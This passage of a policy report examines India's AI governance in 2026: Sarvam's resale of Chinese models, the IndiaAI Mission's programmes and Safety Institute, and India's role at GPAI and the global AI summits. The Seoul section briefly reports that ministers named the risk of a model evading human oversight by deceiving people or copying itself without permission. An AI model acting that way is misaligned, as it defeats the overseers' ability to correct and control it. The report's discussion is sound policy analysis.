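That supervision became a public issue in November 2026, when Sarvam started selling access to Chinese models. Its service, Token Factory, lets businesses use several models through one connection and pay by the amount of text processed. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists models from DeepSeek and Google in Token Factory's catalogue, alongside Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model. All run on GPUs in India.

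In the same week that Sarvam offered access to Chinese AI models, its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Many people online felt let down by Sarvam, which had been the "poster child" for India's attempt to build AI for its own languages and cultures, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026).

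Krishnan defended the company on 25 November, saying the government had found no misuse of its support, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). Sarvam's other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, had said the company used subsidised GPUs to train its own model and privately bought ones for Token Factory. Krishnan relied on what Sarvam had told the ministry and on users' experience, and mentioned no audit. He added that AI companies need revenue and that the mission was still supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model.

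Krishnan also said that government departments use open-weight models because this keeps their data in India. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own hardware. This weakens one common argument for paying for Indian models, because a Chinese open-weight model running on Indian GPUs does not send data abroad, and its developer cannot switch it off. The risk of a cutoff is much greater with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. In June, Krishnan had sought assurances from the United States against sudden loss of access to frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

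The case for Indian models therefore depends more on what a downloaded foreign model cannot provide. Raghavan stresses Indian languages and voice, which matter to people who do not type in English. The developer of a downloaded model also might not release the next version, and running the model does not teach Indian engineers how to train one. Krishnan made a similar argument about robotics in December, when he said that India should develop its own products instead of "merely contributing to innovations led elsewhere", as reported in IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026).

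Vaishnaw puts more emphasis on using AI. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* describes plans to use AI in agriculture, health care and education, though he also said the government was finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU. A farming or health service can run on whichever model works best, so this goal alone does not require Indian models.

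Officials told Business Standard in November that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely, with defence and aerospace among the priorities. Security is a good reason to do so, but using a weaker model in these fields could have serious consequences. Published test results would help departments judge how much capability they would lose.

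Critics of the mission disagree about what it should fund instead. Sahdev argues that governments should subsidise what the market will not provide, and that computing power does not qualify because global competition makes it cheaper every year. He thinks India's real advantage is its many languages, which the mission neglects by spending so little on data. His argument about prices goes too far, because although the cost of matching any given level of AI falls, a country that wants to keep up with the best models needs more computing power each year. The low uptake of GPUs is better evidence for his view that the mission is spending its money on the wrong things.

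The data programme has made some progress on its small budget. The AIKosh platform had more than 9,500 datasets by February 2026. In October, Krishnan launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, attribute Sarvam's turn to Chinese models to policy. They argue that the government backs selected companies without building the wider industry those companies need. Singh's mission did back 12 developers rather than a single champion, but a shortage of funding among Indian deep-tech companies supports their point. In a survey of these companies reported by IANS, 95 per cent had field-tested or commercially deployed their technology, yet 87 per cent had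 no funding or only the earliest stages of funding. The mission's startup financing is meant to fill this gap.

The mission's training programmes have been slow to reach their planned size. In February the Press Information Bureau described support for 13,500 students, from undergraduates to doctoral researchers, and a network of 570 data labs, though these figures are probably targets. Nadkarni reported that by late July the mission had awarded 686 fellowships and set up 27 labs, with work under way on another 188. Prasada reported that 11 hackathons and challenges had produced 62 prototypes and put 20 AI tools to use in public bodies.

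### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, along with the call for Indian models. It works through a network of universities and other research institutions instead of a single laboratory. Its job is to do safety research and develop tests, standards and ways of assessing risk that suit India, such as tests of how models behave in Indian languages.

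The institute belongs to the Safe and Trusted AI component, the smallest in the mission's budget. The component's entire five-year budget of 20.46 crore rupees would rent about 170 H100s for one year at the L1 price. The Governance Guidelines recommend giving the institute "adequate resources".

Much of the component's research began before the institute existed. By December 2024 MeitY had selected eight projects, mostly at universities. IIT Jodhpur is studying machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The National Institute of Technology Raipur is working on bias in health care systems, and Civic Data Labs is building an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre are developing a framework for testing large language models. By July 2026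 there were 13 projects, including work on deepfake detection and risk assessment.

These projects could give Indian regulators useful tools, but none of them tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The institute does not appear to have published such a test. To run one, it would need access to the model, ideally before release, and no Indian law requires developers to provide it. A dispersed network also makes testing harder, because either a developer would have to trust several institutions with a confidential model or the institute would need its own central team.

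The Safety Institute also has weak links with India's cybersecurity agencies. Organisations must report cyber incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the national response team, while another agency protects critical infrastructure. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026) criticises the lack of an integrated legal mechanism connecting these two agencies with the institute. If an AI system were involved in an attack on an Indian bank, the bank would have to tell CERT-In within six hours, but the institute might have to rely on CERT-In for the information.

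## Representing India: from the Global Partnership on AI to the 2026 New Delhi summit

MeitY also represents India when governments meet to discuss AI. Since 2023 it has chaired the Global Partnership on AI, taken part in three summits abroad and organised the fourth, in New Delhi, in February 2026. Its main request has stayed largely the same, that developing countries have access to the computing power, data and skills that AI requires, but India's position on the risks of AI has varied more.

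### Chairing the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brings governments and experts together to support research and practical projects on AI. It had 29 member countries in 2024, according to Digital India's *Global IndiaAI Summit* (2024). China was not a member, as Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* notes. GPAI takes its principles from the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries to which India does not belong.

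Accounts differ on when India's term as chair began. Chaudhuri (2024) dates it from November 2022 in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for Carnegie India, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar was already calling India the chair in November 2023. But GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) names Japan as lead chair for 2023, with India as "Incoming Support Chair". India was lead chair for 2024.

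GPAI's ministers approved that declaration in New Delhi on 13 December 2023. They committed to advancing safe and trustworthy AI at home through regulations, policies or standards "as appropriate", which left each government to decide what to do. They were more specific about development, making sustainable agriculture a new theme for GPAI's projects, promising to seek members among low- and middle-income countries, and backing India's plan to widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms and testbeds. The declaration sets no budget or deadline for any of this. Negotiators told Chaudhuri that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety, which they saw as the main concern of countries like Britain and the United States.

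The ministers also wanted to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", but less than seven months later GPAI agreed to combine with the OECD's work on AI. Jitin Prasada, who had been minister of state for a few weeks, chaired the meeting in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. Under the terms set out in the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024), all OECD and GPAI countries would take part on an equal footing, the two bodies' expert groups would merge, and members would admit newcomers by consensus. Equal standing mattered to India because it would otherwise have had a weaker position than the OECD's own members. GPAI members also welcomed Serbia's election as the next lead chair.

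The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had 44 member countries by February 2026, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. Much of that growth probably came from the merger, which brought in every OECD member, so it is weak evidence that GPAI had reached poorer countries.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Chandrasekhar represented India at the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. He said governments had learned from social media that letting innovation get ahead of regulation leads to toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation", according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). He wanted platforms to be accountable for harm to their users, and a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, to shape the rules. His speech makes MeitY's short-lived permission requirement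 of March 2024 look less like an aberration.

India joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, Chandrasekhar met ministers from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland, and invited all the participants to the GPAI meeting in December. Das (2023) reports in *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit* that he planned to build on the declaration at that meeting, but also warned against demonising AI.

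India sent Abhishek Singh, then an additional secretary at MeitY, to the ministers' meeting at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2024). India was in the middle of a general election, which may explain why it sent an official rather than a minister. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, but India did not, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, India joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the ministers' statement.

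That second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is the most detailed on frontier risks that India has accepted at these summits. It describes two kinds of severe risk, that a model might help non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons and that it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers recognised their role in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous models developed in their countries. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which the risks would be severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit.

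The European Union and ten countries also agreed in Seoul to build a network of AI safety institutes. India was not among them and had no such institute. Chaudhuri found Indian experts and officials divided over whether to create one. Supporters thought it would give developing countries a say in norms that rich states might otherwise write alone. Sceptics feared another regulator, and wondered if India was considering one only because the West wanted it to. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced eight months later, partly met both concerns, since it does research through universities and cannot make rules.

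Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025 with President Emmanuel Macron of France. India had taken part in all five working groups that prepared it, according to Jacob (2025) in the New Indian Express. In a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office of India, Modi called for collective work on governance and standards, but said that governance also meant promoting innovation and giving the Global South access to AI. To illustrate bias, he said that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand would most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data. He spent two sentences on the fear that machines will surpass human intelligence, saying that only humans hold the key to humanity's future.

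According to The Tribune's *India keen on innovation-driven AI, its responsible use*, S. Krishnan said that in Paris India had endorsed the leaders' statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, committed to AI in the public interest, supported a new AI foundation and joined a coalition on AI's environmental effects. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, according to KrASIA's *Modi calls for AI governance and standards at Paris AI summit*.

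India became the next host after Modi (2025) volunteered in *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, where he also asked for GPAI to become "truly global". Krishnan told reporters that India would host the summit later that year and make sure the Global South was well represented. The summit eventually took place in February 2026.

### From safety to impact

MeitY led the organisation of the summit and called it the AI Impact Summit. Krishnan explained the name in an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), saying the organisers had tried to "move away from the emphasis on safety" and towards what AI could do for human development. He traced this to Modi, who had repeatedly told officials not to look at AI with fear. Organisers had already dropped "safety" from the title of the second meeting, the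 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and France followed with the AI Action Summit.

The interviewer mentioned a Pew survey in which 19 per cent of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, against 50 per cent of Americans. Krishnan thought this was partly because AI threatens white-collar work, which makes up a smaller share of jobs in India. He also thought AI could let poorer countries skip stages of development, and offered India's subsidised computing power as a frugal example. He wanted the summit to contain AI's negative effects and to encourage countries not to depend on any one supplier or region.

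In its background note, IndiaAI promised a shift from "high-level political statements to demonstrable impact". The organisers chose three guiding principles, or "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven themes, or "chakras". They also ran a competition for AI applications in fields such as health, farming and climate. According to official figures reported in Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans* (2026), hundreds of thousands of people attended, with representatives from 118 countries.

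Each theme led to at least one initiative or document, which the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) mentions by name or describes.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
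| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on AI infrastructure |

### A declaration that almost everyone could sign

The declaration describes nearly all these initiatives as voluntary and creates no binding obligations. In most cases the countries only "take note" of an initiative, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without promising support. The charter deals with India's oldest request, wider access to AI resources, but the declaration does not commit any country to supply chips, data or money.

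Counts of the declaration's endorsers vary because countries kept joining. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February. The version published by India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on a government information portal, gives a total of 91.

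The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed it, as did Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Getting American and British support was a diplomatic success after both countries' refusal in Paris. Krishnan's promise about the Global South had a more mixed result. The embassy's list includes many developing countries in Asia and Latin America but only 12 of Africa's 54 states. It omits South Africa and Nigeria, although Nigeria had joined the Seoul ministers' statement.

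The declaration contains very little about danger and does not use the words "safety" or "risk". The theme called "Safe and Trusted AI" before the summit became "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration. The declaration recognises the importance of security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policies that allow innovation, but does not mention the thresholds or outside evaluations in the Seoul statement.

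### Company commitments and investment

On 19 February Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, voluntary promises by leading AI companies. Four developers backed by the IndiaAI Mission (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket) also joined the commitments, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

The companies promised to study how people use AI and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, and to improve the testing of AI systems across languages, cultures and local settings, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Nadkarni says the usage data should help governments judge AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Better tests in Indian languages would also be useful to MeitY's own safety institute. Neither promise requires a company to test a model for dangerous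 abilities or to hold back one that has them.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the total investment announced at the summit at $200 billion. Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than 150 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. But these figures are what companies intend to spend, and companies can delay or shrink their plans if demand is lower than they expected. The mission has had trouble finding users for its GPUs, which is a reason for caution.

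In the same month, India signed the Pax Silica declaration with the United States (AI Now Institute, *Reframing Impact*, 2026). Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Joining it may make India's supplies more secure, but it also ties India more closely to one partner, which conflicts somewhat with Krishnan's advice not to depend on any one region.

### The search for a consensus on copyright

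Vaishnaw also wanted the summit to produce "some sort of consensus" on copyright. AI companies train their models on books, films, journalism and other work, often without the creators' permission. On 16 February, Vaishnaw spoke alongside Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body. Vaishnaw said that a simple regulation would probably not balance creators' rights against innovation. He wanted agreement among countries and the kind of "techno-legal" solution he later proposed for AI in general, according to TelecomLive's *India seeks global consensus on AI, IP & copyright protection* (2026).

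He did not get that consensus in the declaration, which does not mention copyright. The 2023 GPAI declaration had at least listed the protection of intellectual property as a concern.

On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI in its copyright case against OpenAI. Nadkarni reports that the court found, at this preliminary stage, that storing ANI's work to train language models fell under the Copyright Act's fair-dealing exception, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT's answers substantially reproduced its reports. The case is not over, but the court's early reasoning favours AI developers, whereas Vaishnaw had stressed protecting creators.

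### Criticism of the summit

Before the summit, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, objected that safety was only one of seven themes even though the other six depended on it. She gave the example of an AI system that advises small farmers. If its developers train it for average accuracy, it may fail in unusual weather, and a confident but wrong forecast could harm a farmer more than an uncertain one. Ray also noticed that the IndiaAI Safety Institute was missing from the agenda.

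Krishnan's reasons for the new name partly answer Ray's criticism. The organisers did not want fear to dominate a meeting about development, but they did make room for safety. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026) describes a session on how developing economies could act together on safety standards for frontier AI. But the declaration reflected so little of this discussion that it strengthened Ray's criticism. The organisers' best defence is probably that a text as detailed as Seoul's would have attracted fewer signatures. That is plausible given what happened in Paris, though it means that India accepted a less demanding agreement to get more signatures.

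Vaishnaw moved closer to the critics within the year. In June, four months after the summit, he called for an AI law and gave the age of the IT Act as his reason, but by October he was citing AI's risks.

Civil society groups had a different complaint. AI Now Institute's *Road to Summit Launch Essay* (2026), from a New York research group critical of large technology companies, called the official themes broad and "unfocused". It argued that the summits give civil society only a limited opportunity to take part and do not treat it as an equal. After the summit, the institute urged campaigners to contrast grand promises of economic transformation with the experiences of data workers and local resistance to data centres. The declaration supports "multistakeholder engagement" in general terms, but MeitY gave civil society no seat on the expert committee it formed two months later.

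### What had followed by December 2026

Few of the summit's outcomes have a deadline by which they can be checked. The companies have until the next summit to publish their findings on AI use. The investment pledges are mostly for infrastructure, which takes years to build, so ten months was too short to judge them.

At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 18 June, Modi repeated the slogan from his summit speech, M.A.N.A.V. (*manav* is Hindi for "human"), and said that for India AI means "all inclusive". Nadkarni thought recent geopolitical developments over access to AI models had given this message more weight. Krishnan was asking the United States for assurances about such access that month.

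The most concrete follow-up at home is a list of suggestions from ministries on where and how the government could use AI. Krishnan said in July that they had sent in about 762. This response shows that the summit, or MeitY's requests after it, got the attention of other departments. But a suggestion needs a budget, data and a responsible official before it becomes a public service. The AI Governance and Economic Group, which already has to judge which uses of AI the country is ready for, is the obvious body to decide which suggestions go ahead.
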